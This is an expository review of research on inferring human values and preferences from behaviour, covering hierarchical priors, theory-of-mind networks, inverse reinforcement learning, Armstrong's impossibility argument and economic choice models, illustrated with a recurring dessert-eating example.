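For someone who eats dessert with frequency p over n nights, s² is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)). With μ = 0 and τ = 1, this gives:

| Record | Tendency from own record | s² | Weight w | Estimate |
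|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 desserts in 10 nights | 0.847 | 0.476 | 0.677 | 0.57 |
| 70 desserts in 100 nights | 0.847 | 0.048 | 0.955 | 0.81 |

Statisticians call this movement towards the population mean shrinkage. After ten nights the observer should expect dessert on about 64 nights in 100, not 70, because a run of seven in ten is partly luck. After a hundred nights the population hardly matters, even if the observer has picked the wrong one. With a mean of −1 in log-odds, which might suit people on a slimming programme, the estimate would be 0.25 after ten nights and 0.76 after a hundred, or about 56 and 68 nights in 100.

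Shrinkage helps most with extreme records. If someone ate dessert on all ten nights, an estimate from their record alone gives them no chance of ever skipping it. When that record is combined with the population, their most probable tendency is 1.63, or dessert on 84 nights in 100. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), an economic study of giving, uses shrinkage to reduce overfitting, in which a model treats accidents of a small sample as lasting features of a person. Reducing overfitting improves predictions of choices that were not used to fit the model.

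But a few people do eat dessert on 95 nights in 100. They have a 60 per cent chance of a perfect record over ten nights, and for them an estimate of 84 is too low. *From Individual Trajectories to Population Densities* (2026), which applies the same weights to biological growth curves, warns that shrinkage can worsen the fit for individuals far from the mean even while it improves the description of the population. So a population prior helps the average person but can make estimates less accurate for people whose values are unusual.

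### Eight answers about a runaway car

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one scenario the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside it. A session has 13 such scenarios. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries.

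Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a hierarchical model to some of these answers. They gave each respondent 18 weights, one for each abstract feature of the people at risk, such as being old, being female or being a doctor. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it saves, and the respondent picks between the two outcomes by the Boltzmann rule. The weights of respondent i come from a population distribution:

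wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the group's average, which Kim and colleagues call its norm. The matrix Σ_g describes how much members of the group differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expected, for example, that a culture that values infants highly would also value pregnancy highly. Suppose those two weights have a correlation of 0.8. If the model learns that somebody's weight on infants is one standard deviation above average, it raises its estimate of their weight on pregnancy by 0.8 standard deviations, even without data on how they value pregnancy.

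The model inferred a Danish norm and a set of weights for each person from 1,287 answers by 99 randomly chosen Danes. Kim and colleagues then tested its predictions on people drawn from a pool of 10,000 respondents, using the first 13 answers each had given. The model learned from eight of a person's answers and predicted the other five. Eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 256 kinds of person, which is far too few to determine 18 weights, so the rest of the information has to come from other people.

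The experiment varied the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version that estimated each person separately did not improve as the sample grew, because it used no data from one respondent to estimate another. Two versions that gave everyone the same weights did improve, but could not represent disagreement. The hierarchical model improved steadily and predicted more accurately than the other three.

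This model learns a prior over reward functions. Kim and colleagues assumed its planner, the Boltzmann rule, rather than learning it. So if people in a hurry tend to leave the car on its course, the model will treat that tendency as part of their morality. The prediction test also put all the sampled respondents into one group, so it doesn't show how much it would help an AI to know which country a person comes from.

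### A network that learns what its population is like

Kim and colleagues specified the form of the population distribution and estimated only its parameters. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) used meta-learning to learn the form as well. Meta-learning means training a system on many related problems so that it learns new ones quickly. Here, each problem was to predict what an unfamiliar agent would do after seeing a little of its past behaviour.

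ToMnet, the network built by Rabinowitz and colleagues, has three parts. The first turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up to get a summary of the agent's character. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third predicts the agent's next action from both summaries and the present situation. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the knowledge stored in the trained network a general theory of mind, because it reflects what all the agents in training had in common. They call the summary of one agent an agent-specific theory of mind. The two correspond to a prior and a posterior over behaviour.

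Their first experiment shows the correspondence most clearly, because the right answer has a formula. The agents moved at random on a grid, with five possible actions, and each agent had its own fixed probabilities for the five. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter α. A low α produces agents that nearly always repeat one action, and a high α produces agents that vary. If an observer has seen an agent take a certain action k times out of n, the Bayesian prediction that it will do so next is

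(α + k) / (5α + n)

Before any observation, the predicted probability of each action is 0.2. After the observer sees one move left, the probability of another is 0.96 if α = 0.01 but only 0.25 if α = 3. One observation therefore reveals almost everything about an agent from the first population but almost nothing about one from the second. ToMnet was not given the formula, but after training on a thousand agents from one population, its predictions came close to the formula's. A network trained on one population predicted agents from another less well. A network trained on a mixture of the two extremes learned to infer which kind of agent it was observing.

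In the next experiment, each agent wanted some of four coloured objects more than others, received a small penalty for every step, and planned perfectly. After seeing one journey, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would go for in a new maze. It also made sensible predictions about agents it had never seen, for example that an agent able to reach only one object would take that one. When the researchers raised the step penalty for a fifth of the agents, the network treated a long detour to an object as good evidence that the agent wanted it and a short trip as weak evidence, since an agent with a high penalty takes whatever is nearest.

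Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as, in effect, inverse reinforcement learning, although the training doesn't require the network to represent a reward. When the network summarized each agent in only two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had similar summaries. But these agents made no mistakes, so the network could capture what they wanted just by summarizing what they did. It would give the dessert eater the same summary under both readings.

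Later experiments included agents that could be wrong about where objects were. Some agents could see only nearby squares, and objects sometimes changed places while an agent was too far away to notice. ToMnet had no built-in concept of belief, but it predicted that such an agent would keep heading to where it had last seen its favourite object. It made this prediction even when no objects had changed places during its training, so it had learned the effect of limited sight from ordinary behaviour. However, all the agents were programs in small grid worlds, and ToMnet could see the whole grid.

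### A starting point for learning rewards

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applies meta-learning directly to reward functions. The reward function is a neural network that takes an image as input and scores each place in it. Such a network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, most of them useless in a new setting, so a prior has to rule those out.

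Their method, MandRIL, looks for a good place to start learning. Let θ be the network's initial settings. For each training task the procedure is:

1. Measure how badly the rewards given by θ explain a few demonstrations of the task, and call this the loss.
2. Take a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This gives settings adapted to the task, φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α is now the size of the step and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss.
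3. Measure how badly φ explains other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Change θ so that the error in step 3 gets smaller.

After many tasks, θ is a starting point from which a few steps lead to a good reward function for a new task. It acts as a prior because a learner that takes only a few steps can't get far from where it began. In the dessert example, suppose the learner starts at the population mean of 0 and uses the same normal approximation for the evidence from ten nights. With a step size of 0.32, the first step leads to 0.57, which is exactly the hierarchical estimate, and a second leads to 0.76. Stopping early keeps the estimate closer to the population mean, as the weight w does. Xu and colleagues point out that the equivalence to a normal prior is exact only for simple losses like this one, and is a rough analogy for deep networks.

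In one set of tests in simulated houses, the learner saw five demonstrations of a task such as carrying a cup to a bedroom, inferred a reward function, and planned with it. On new carrying tasks in familiar houses, its plans succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for a reward function learned from scratch. In unfamiliar houses, the figures were 56.3 and 48.1 per cent. Before the network adapted to the demonstrations, it succeeded on only 6.0 per cent of the tasks in familiar houses and 4.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones, so nearly all the success depended on fitting the prior to the demonstrations.

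Xu and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of training one reward function to do as well as possible on average across all the tasks, then adjusting it to the new task. This did worse than starting from scratch, at 37.3 per cent in familiar houses and 38.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The analogy with people is loose, but it suggests that an AI could know what the typical person values and still be badly prepared to learn what Miriam values, if it had no information about how people differ.

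The analogy is loose because this prior is over the rewards of different tasks, rather than the rewards of different people. All the demonstrations also come from one kind of planner, which applies the Boltzmann rule to whole paths, so the prior does not account for systematic mistakes.

### Habits, and the shortest way to work

People make systematic mistakes, which Boltzmann rationality predicts badly because it treats each mistake as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A on each of the last four days. If the observer already knows the reward function, Boltzmann rationality predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first, whereas most people would predict route A.

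Their solution is to apply the Boltzmann rule to policies instead of paths:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the total reward policy π is expected to earn, with later rewards counting for less, and β again measures how reliably people do well. Better policies are more probable, but each person keeps using whichever policy they have, so their past actions are evidence about their future ones.

In a simplified version of the example, every walker takes a favourite route on 80 per cent of days and each of the other two on 10 per cent. Here the formula gives prior probabilities of 0.7 that the favourite is B, 0.2 that it is A and 0.1 that it is C. Before watching anyone, the observer predicts route A with probability 0.24. After seeing a walker take route A for one day, the observer predicts it for the next day with probability 0.57, and after four days on that route, with probability 0.80.

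Realistic settings have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a situation and a random list of numbers and returns an action. Each list of numbers stands for a different policy. The training favors policies that earn high reward and also favors variety among them. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict the next move from the earlier ones. This method uses no human data, but it does need a model of the environment and the reward function.

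They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup in a shared kitchen. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's recorded games, and it adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes. If a player kept making the same poor move in the same spot, the policy distribution learned to predict that move.

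The cooperation results are harder to interpret. A computer partner trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than one trained with Boltzmann rationality, but its teammate was a program that imitated human players, not a person. Giving the computer partner a memory of its teammate's earlier moves made little difference, so the gain seems to have come from practising with a realistic variety of players rather than from adjusting to a particular teammate. However, Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

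This is a prior over policies, and it assumes the reward is known. In Overcooked the aim is to deliver soup, so any departure from the best way to do that is a mistake by definition. On the walk to work, the observer knows that the person only wants to arrive quickly. Suppose instead that one walker in ten likes route A for its own sake, perhaps because it crosses a park, and that 70 per cent of these walkers have A as their favourite. Of the other walkers, 20 per cent have A as their favourite out of habit. An observer who is sure that A is someone's favourite should put the probability that they like it for its own sake at 0.07 out of 0.25, or 28 per cent. As with the dessert eater, watching for longer won't change that figure.

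Laidlaw and Dragan hope that future work will use their model in reverse, to infer rewards from behaviour. They argue that a model which can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of finding the right reward when it isn't. That is a good reason to reject plain Boltzmann rationality in kitchens like these, though the walker shows that predicting behaviour well isn't enough to find the right reward. The formula also assumes that a person's policy stays the same, which wouldn't hold for a newcomer who is still trying out routes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that most work on learning from imperfect people makes the same assumption.

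### Programs, reaction times and houses

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made all these priors richer without changing what they are priors over. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neural prior over policies with one made of computer programs. Its system, ROTE, gives a language model some of an agent's actions and has it write short Python programs that would produce them, such as one that patrols the edge of the grid. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' theorem. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less probable relative to one that predicted correctly.

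In one test, 10 people acted out simple routines in a grid world and 25 others tried to predict their next moves. ROTE was about as accurate as the human predictors overall. It was better than they were at mechanical patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, and worse at purposeful ones, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. The participants were told to follow a script, which suits a method that looks for scripts. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, ROTE infers a policy but not a reward. Jha and colleagues regard that as an advantage, and for prediction it is, because nobody needs to know a pedestrian's deepest wishes to predict that they will wait for the green light.

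Other researchers have continued to learn reward functions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses the problem that each user gives a robot too few labelled examples to train their own reward model. The method first uses everyone's data to learn how to describe situations, then fits one reward function to each cluster of similar users. A new user gets a cluster's reward function, which is a coarser kind of shrinkage than moving each person's estimate part of the way to the mean.

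A population prior is most likely to fail with people unlike those it was learned from. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tested this in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on choices by many simulated people with different reward functions. Given a few choices by a new person, the network predicted that person's other choices without further training. It was right 92.5 per cent of the time for new people from the same population, but only 69.4 per cent for people from a different one.

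They trace the problem to the choices themselves, which reveal which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when they care more. Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 22,451 Moral Machine judgements by Americans, who answered fastest in the scenarios where the model was surest of their answer. In the standard model of decision times that Sun and colleagues use, the difference in value between two options is

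½ × (average choice) / (average time)

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Someone who eats dessert on 70 nights in 100 has an average choice of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If their average decision takes 0.236 of the model's units of time, the difference is 0.85, the same figure as before. With response times included, accuracy on the unfamiliar population rose to 87.5 per cent, while accuracy on the familiar one slipped to 90.5.

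Sun and colleagues go further and claim that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their theorem shows this only for a one-layer network that has to turn a summary of the choices into a reward function by a fixed linear rule. Under the Boltzmann rule, the frequency of a choice reveals the strength of the preference behind it, which is how 7 nights in 10 became 0.85. A different method of inference could use that information, given enough choices. Their guarantee for response times depends on averaging over many people with identical rewards, so it isn't yet a guarantee about one person.

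The effect was also smaller with real people. In data from 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods, the network saw 16 choices by each new person. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent for participants set aside as a new type, and from 67.5 to 71.0 per cent for the rest. Response times are useful evidence of how strong a preference is, but a quick choice of dessert may reflect a strong craving as easily as a strong value.

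*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) comes closest so far to a prior over both values and planners. It trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without specifying which house the person had in mind. The blocks can be arranged in more than 10^400 ways, but the training goals came from a dataset of houses, so the assistant learned what houses tend to be like. It could dig out a foundation as soon as the player had marked the outline, and leave the decoration until it had more information.

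For the planner, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of how people build, using 18 recorded sessions by five players. The table shows four of them. The prediction error is for players building alone, and lower is better.

| Model of the player | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to build as well as possible | 6.85 | 100% |
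| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates players but also plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The two models that start from the reward build much too well to be realistic models of people. The pure imitation model predicts single moves best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model comes close to people on both measures, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant. Real players rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

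Laidlaw and colleagues could fit the planner separately from the goals because they already knew the goals. They chose each house themselves and showed it to the player as a transparent blueprint, so any block in the wrong place was clearly a mistake. Someone observing the dessert eater has no known goal to compare the dinners with.

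## Why does learning the typical person from behaviour lead in a circle, and what breaks it?

An observer that doesn't know people's goals has to learn what mistakes they make from behaviour that already contains those mistakes. The bootstrapping problem is that the observer needs a model of people to interpret their behaviour, but has to learn that model from behaviour it has already interpreted.

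It already arises with the person who eats dessert on 70 nights in 100. Under the Boltzmann rule, that record reveals a pull towards dessert of 0.85. The pull is the sum of the value v that the person puts on dessert and the temptation t that they don't endorse:

v + t = 0.85

The observer needs t to find v. Pooling other people's dinners doesn't supply t, because each dinner also reveals only a sum. With a million people, the observer would know the average sum almost exactly, but the average of v could still be anything. Armstrong made the general point in 2020 that the theorem he proved with Mindermann still applies to an algorithm that has the complete policy of every human being.

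### A hand of poker

Armstrong had suggested a way out in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post about a poker player. Alice calls a bet by Bob. She may want money and expect to win the hand, or she may want Bob and expect to lose the hand to him. Readers had pointed out that the rest of her life would soon show which is true, including how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards.

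Armstrong agreed that this works for a human Alice. But there could be another Alice who wants Bob and behaves, in every situation, exactly like the one who wants money. People rule her out because they share many assumptions about what humans are like. For example, they mostly agree about when somebody is angry. He therefore called value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could extract the assumptions that people already use on each other and give those to the AI, instead of deriving the right ones from first principles.

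A commenter asked how anyone could do the extraction without already having a way to learn values, and why learning how people infer each other's values should be easier than learning the values themselves. Armstrong replied that the method of inference is reusable, since an AI that learned it from people could then infer anyone's values. He also thought that how people infer each other's values is part of the definition of human values, so an AI that left it out would have nothing definite to look for. The commenter accepted that reuse might save some computation but saw no conceptual progress, because "you have to start somewhere".

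The critic also worried that the AI would copy people's errors. If Bob thinks Alice wants money and she actually wants something else, an AI that judges her wants as Bob does will be wrong too. Armstrong asked what "actually" meant. The critic suggested that it meant whatever Bob would conclude after much more time and information, but admitted that this was only a pseudo-definition. The critic still rejected any design in which an AI acts on people's present opinions of each other.

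Armstrong then restated his plan, in which the AI would look in the brain for "proto-preferences", the components of preferences, and combine them in a way that respects what people want their preferences to be. The critic answered that behaviour doesn't identify proto-preferences either, or the algorithms by which people learn about one another's proto-preferences, and asked whether Armstrong still stood by the original proposal. Armstrong conceded the point and said his sentence was poorly phrased. He agreed that extracting people's normative assumptions is no easier than extracting their proto-preferences, though he didn't think extracting proto-preferences was impossible.

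Asking people about temptation doesn't break the circle, because answering a question is also behaviour, and something may distort it, such as a wish to sound disciplined. Suppose the observer asks a million people how strong the temptation of a visible dessert is, and their answers average 1.5. If people overstate the temptation by g, its true strength is t = 1.5 − g, and the value the dessert eater places on dessert is v = g − 0.65. The eater would rather skip dessert if g = 0, but likes it as much as their conduct suggests if g = 1.5. The observer still can't work out v without knowing g.

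Reading more widely does not break the circle. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before taking this as a statement of human values, a sensible reader would want to know whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how war has changed since. To use the answers, the reader must already know roughly what people want and how they tend to be biased. Greater intelligence would not remove the difficulty, just as it would not help a learner classify pictures correctly if all its examples were mislabelled.

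### Starting with goals that somebody already knows

One of the grid-world methods Shah described to Filan starts from tasks whose goals are known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) compared this starting point with four others.

Their simulated people walked around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. A step sometimes slipped sideways. One walker planned perfectly, and five others each had a systematic flaw:

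- A naive walker gave in to nearby rewards without foreseeing it.
- A sophisticated walker foresaw the temptation and took a detour around it.
- A myopic walker could not plan far ahead.
- An overconfident walker underestimated the risk of slipping.
- An underconfident walker overestimated that risk.

The researchers also made a version of each walker that chose among actions by the Boltzmann rule, which gave them twelve in total.

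A neural network served as the planner, taking a grid and a reward function and returning a policy. To reproduce a walker's behaviour, the researchers could adjust the network alone, the rewards alone, or both together. They scored an inferred reward function by measuring how much of the true reward an optimal planner earned when pursuing it. They also tested how well each combination of planner and rewards predicted the walker's moves after the walls changed. The middle column of the table gives the average over all twelve walkers, and the last column gives results for the perfect planner.

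| What the system assumed | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The walker is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The walker is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| The goals of some tasks are known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The walker is close to optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Nothing about how good the walker is | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version in the last row predicted the walkers' moves best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. It had no way to rule out the sign-reversed description of a walker, which fits the behaviour equally well. Anyone choosing among these systems by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was worst at inferring people's goals.

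Known goals would also break the circle in the case of dessert. Suppose a game pays one point for either a red or a blue token, and the player can see only the red one without opening a cupboard. Because the tokens are worth the same, any preference for red comes from its being in plain sight. If the player takes the red token 82 times in 100, the pull of being in plain sight is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. Subtracting this from 0.85 gives a value of −0.65 for dessert.

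That subtraction relies on two assumptions. The first is that being in view has the same effect for a pudding as for a token. Shah and colleagues make the corresponding assumption, that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they call it strong because people may well have different biases in different tasks. The second is that the observer is right about the goals of the known tasks. Shah and colleagues justify this by saying that we have strong priors about what people are trying to achieve. The observer therefore starts with a small model of typical values.

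In some activities the rules make such a model easy to accept. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer from where the players served what they believed about their chances, and the researchers concluded that distorted beliefs explained the poor choices. But no rules set the goal when an AI helps with somebody's dinner or career. The method also used many known goals. Of 8,000 policies, 7,000 came with their rewards, and the system had to infer only the remaining 1,000.

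Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their results. When they replaced the network with an exact planning program, it earned 98.1 per cent for the perfect planner, compared with 86.9 for the network trained on known goals. They concluded that an approximate planner's errors reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. Their figures support a more favourable view, because real people surely make some random errors, and the exact program did better than the network for only one of the six walkers that made them. It did better for all six walkers without random errors, and its average over all twelve was 71.9 per cent.

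They hoped that later researchers would learn a prior over planners and use data from real people. The work on Overcooked and Minecraft has since used real players, but the researchers knew the goals of the tasks. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little research on inferring what people want when their rationality is limited.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The version that earned 86.4 per cent needed no known goals. Its planner started as an imitation of an optimal agent, which was enough to exclude the reversed description, and then changed together with the rewards.

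Assuming near-rationality at the start helps less with temptation. If the observer begins by assuming that the dessert eater isn't tempted, a value of 0.85 already fits the record perfectly, and further fitting won't change it. The walkers most like the tempted eater were the naive ones that also made random errors. For them, the near-optimal start earned only 75.8 per cent, compared with 77.3 for the plain Boltzmann assumption and 98.5 when the goals were known. The assumption of near-rationality works best for people whose mistakes are small or scattered. When someone has a regular weakness, an observer who assumes near-rationality tends to mistake it for a preference.

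The discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* includes a more extreme case, in which aliens try to learn what humans want. A commenter suggested that they could learn this from how humans spend energy, which is always scarce. The reply was that the aliens would first need a very good model of human irrationality. Otherwise they might notice all the chances to profit that people pass up and conclude that people don't want to be rich.

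Someone then proposed a test in which the aliens point out such a chance to the person. If the person takes it, they probably hadn't noticed it before. The test is sensible, but it gets difficult when the person noticed the chance long ago, took a better one and forgot. It is harder still when an assistant reminds someone that there is a cake in the cupboard. The person might then eat it, either because they had forgotten it was there or because the reminder tempted them.

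### What economists fix in advance

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices for decades, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that their standard model is equivalent to a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. The equations are the same, but economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to influences that the person sees and the observer doesn't, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to the way people choose.

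In that model, choices reveal differences in long-run value. If Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a in state s plus the value of everything it leads to, then

ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The choices do not reveal how the long-run value divides between the present and the future. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. The altered reward function

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

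produces the same policy as r, where s′ is the next state, E is an average over what that state might be, and β is now the weight on later rewards. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity, provided that people choose as the model assumes.

Suppose eating dessert always makes the next morning sluggish, and the person gives the morning full weight. The dessert and the morning after it are worth 0.85 together. The dessert could be worth 0.85 and the morning 0, or the dessert could be worth 1.85 and the morning −1. The person behaves the same way in both cases.

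The usual remedy is an anchor action, whose reward the economist fixes in every state before looking at the data. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine can go into the model directly. Kang shows in three steps why an anchor is enough. First, the odds of each choice give the long-run value of every action relative to the anchor's. Second, the anchor's fixed reward leads to an equation with exactly one solution for the value of each state. Third, subtracting the value of the future from each action's long-run value leaves its immediate reward.

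Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the choices perfectly. Both descriptions are fair, because a wrong anchor doesn't affect predictions of present choices but can make predictions wrong once the options change. An economist who sets the value of every morning at 0 will find that dessert is worth 0.85 and will predict the person's present choices exactly. If a bakery then sells a lighter dessert that doesn't make the next morning sluggish, the economist will predict that the person eats it on 70 nights in 100. But if a sluggish morning is really worth −1, the person will eat it on 86. An AI that rearranges things on somebody's behalf will constantly have to predict choices among changed options.

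The lighter dessert can also be used to check the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching a person in two environments can identify their rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. A rise from 70 nights to 86 would show how much the person minds the mornings.

An observer can answer some questions without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that an observer can treat the logarithm of the person's own policy as if it were the reward and still compare two plans correctly. If the person eats dessert with probability 0.7, eating it every night beats never eating it by ln 0.7 − ln 0.3, or 0.85 a night, regardless of how that difference is split between evening and morning. The units depend on how random the person's choices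 are, because somebody who cared twice as much and chose twice as erratically would behave in the same way.

None of these results separates value from temptation. The new dessert would show that the evening is worth 1.85 and the morning −1, but if a temptation of 1.5 is present on both occasions, the 1.85 includes it. The comparison by van der Laan and colleagues would then favour serving dessert every night to a person who would rather skip it. Economists also usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the facts. This leaves one fewer unknown but excludes the forgetful eater. Economists could solve a related problem thoroughly because they took the planner as given.

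### Choices that change with the setting

Other economists start from the fact that people choose differently among the same options depending on how they are presented, which these economists call the frame. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that an analyst should count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the worse one when both are available, whatever the frame. Under this rule, the analyst can't rank eating dessert against skipping it for somebody who always eats dessert on the table but never fetches it from the cupboard. The rule doesn't settle whether the person is tempted by dessert they can see or forgets dessert they can't. That is prudent, but it doesn't help an assistant decide whether to put dessert on the shopping list. Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst discard choices made in frames that confuse people, but deciding which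 frames do so requires a standard for what counts as a mistake.

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck went further in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020) by comparing a whole population's choices under different frames. Suppose that 70 people in 100 eat dessert when it is on the table, and 34 do when they have to ask for it. If seeing a dessert never puts anyone off, the 34 who ask for it would also eat it if it were on the table, and the 30 who refuse it on the table wouldn't ask for it. The other 36 eat dessert only when it is on the table, so their choice depends on the frame.

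If people who choose the same way in both frames are choosing what they prefer, then 34 of those 64 people, or 53 per cent, want dessert. We still don't know what the other 36 want, so the share of the whole population that wants dessert lies somewhere between 34 per cent, if none of the 36 want it (the tempted reading), and 70 per cent, if all of them do (the forgetful reading). An analyst who wants a single figure must also assume something about how people's preferences relate to their susceptibility to the frame. If the two are unrelated, 53 per cent of the whole population wants dessert.

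This method narrows the average value of dessert, which could previously have been anything, without needing a list of typical desires or a detailed psychology. But its assumption about consistent people is normative and will sometimes be wrong. For example, a person with a craving strong enough to send them to the cupboard chooses dessert in both frames, so the method counts them as wanting it. The method also gives the AI only a range for the population, when at dinner the AI needs to know what one of the 36 wants.

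### Two programs that play the same cards

One participant in the poker discussion asked what data could teach an AI about human mistakes, since the theorem holds even if the AI knows everything a person would do. The answer was to look inside the agent. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* introduces algorithms that produce the same actions even though a reader would attribute different preferences to them, and a sequel gives two such algorithms for Alice's game.

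In a simplified version, both programs call a bet when the expected score of calling is above zero. The money-loving program scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1. For a hand where it estimates Alice's chance of winning at 0.8, calling has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The Bob-loving program scores losing to Bob as 1 and beating him as −1. It also misjudges the cards, so its estimate of Alice's chance is always 1 minus the other program's. For the same hand it estimates her chance at 0.2, so calling has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 again. The expected scores match on every hand, so the programs always make the same calls, and an observer at the table can't tell them apart, although a programmer could by reading the code.

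This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about observers who see only the policy. As Armstrong acknowledged in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, it does require assuming that the agent prefers what its internal models mark as good. Hardly anybody would object to that assumption for a short program with sensibly named variables, but it is easier to dispute for brains, which are less clearly organised.

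When his critic pressed him to say what a proto-preference in a brain would be, Armstrong gave a definition. People build partial models of situations, real or imagined, and within them they label some actions or outcomes as better than others. A model together with its label is a proto-preference. The critic found this "usefully specific" and raised a series of difficulties:

- The AI will be in situations the person has never modelled, so it needs the person's way of building and labelling models, and not only the existing ones.
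- If it copies the person's models, it also copies their mistakes, for example about engineering.
- An AI that considers far more actions than a person would will often find odd cases in which the person's models give bad answers.
- The models get much of their meaning from the person's senses, tools and social surroundings, which the AI would replace with its own.
- Most neuroscientists, the critic predicted, would say that they can't extract such models and won't be able to in ten years.
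- A brain that imagines somebody else's wishes contains labels that aren't its owner's, and nobody has a rigorous way to tell whose they are.

Armstrong replied with the example of a person who thinks "if someone is drowning, I should help them". The terms in this thought are vague, but each has clear central cases. The AI could treat the preference as strong in those cases and weaker in less central ones, and it could rescue the swimmer by means the person had never heard of. This is a good answer to the worry about copying a person's narrow view, because the thought doesn't specify a method of rescue. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about neuroscience, where Armstrong admitted that he had been "a bit glib". He meant his appeal to brain science as something close to science fiction for now.

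Armstrong also said that he didn't think reflexes embody values, although people's attitudes towards their own reflexes could count. A scanner might show that the dessert eater's hand starts to move before they have formed any model of the evening. Under Armstrong's rule, the movement wouldn't be evidence of what they value. But the rule is itself a normative assumption, and someone who thought that our quickest responses are our most honest ones would reject it.

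There may also be no single set of scores to find. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (2017), by a researcher who writes as orthonormal, describes a toy agent with three rankings of outcomes. The agent takes an option if at least two of the rankings place it above every alternative, and otherwise picks at random. Suppose the rankings are cake, fruit, cheese; fruit, cheese, cake; and cheese, cake, fruit. Offered two foods at a time, the agent always takes cake over fruit, fruit over cheese, and cheese over cake. No reward function that gives each food one score can describe those choices as preferences, but an observer who looked inside the agent would find the three rankings and the voting rule that combines them.

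Even so, orthonormal suggests a modest test that an AI could pass. If all three rankings place one outcome above another, the AI should not bring about the worse outcome when it could have brought about the better one. For real brains, orthonormal's hope also assumes that something in the brain evaluates outcomes between observation and action, and that the parts involved have been at least somewhat selected for performing well. The second assumption is near-rationality again, applied to the parts of a mind instead of the whole person.

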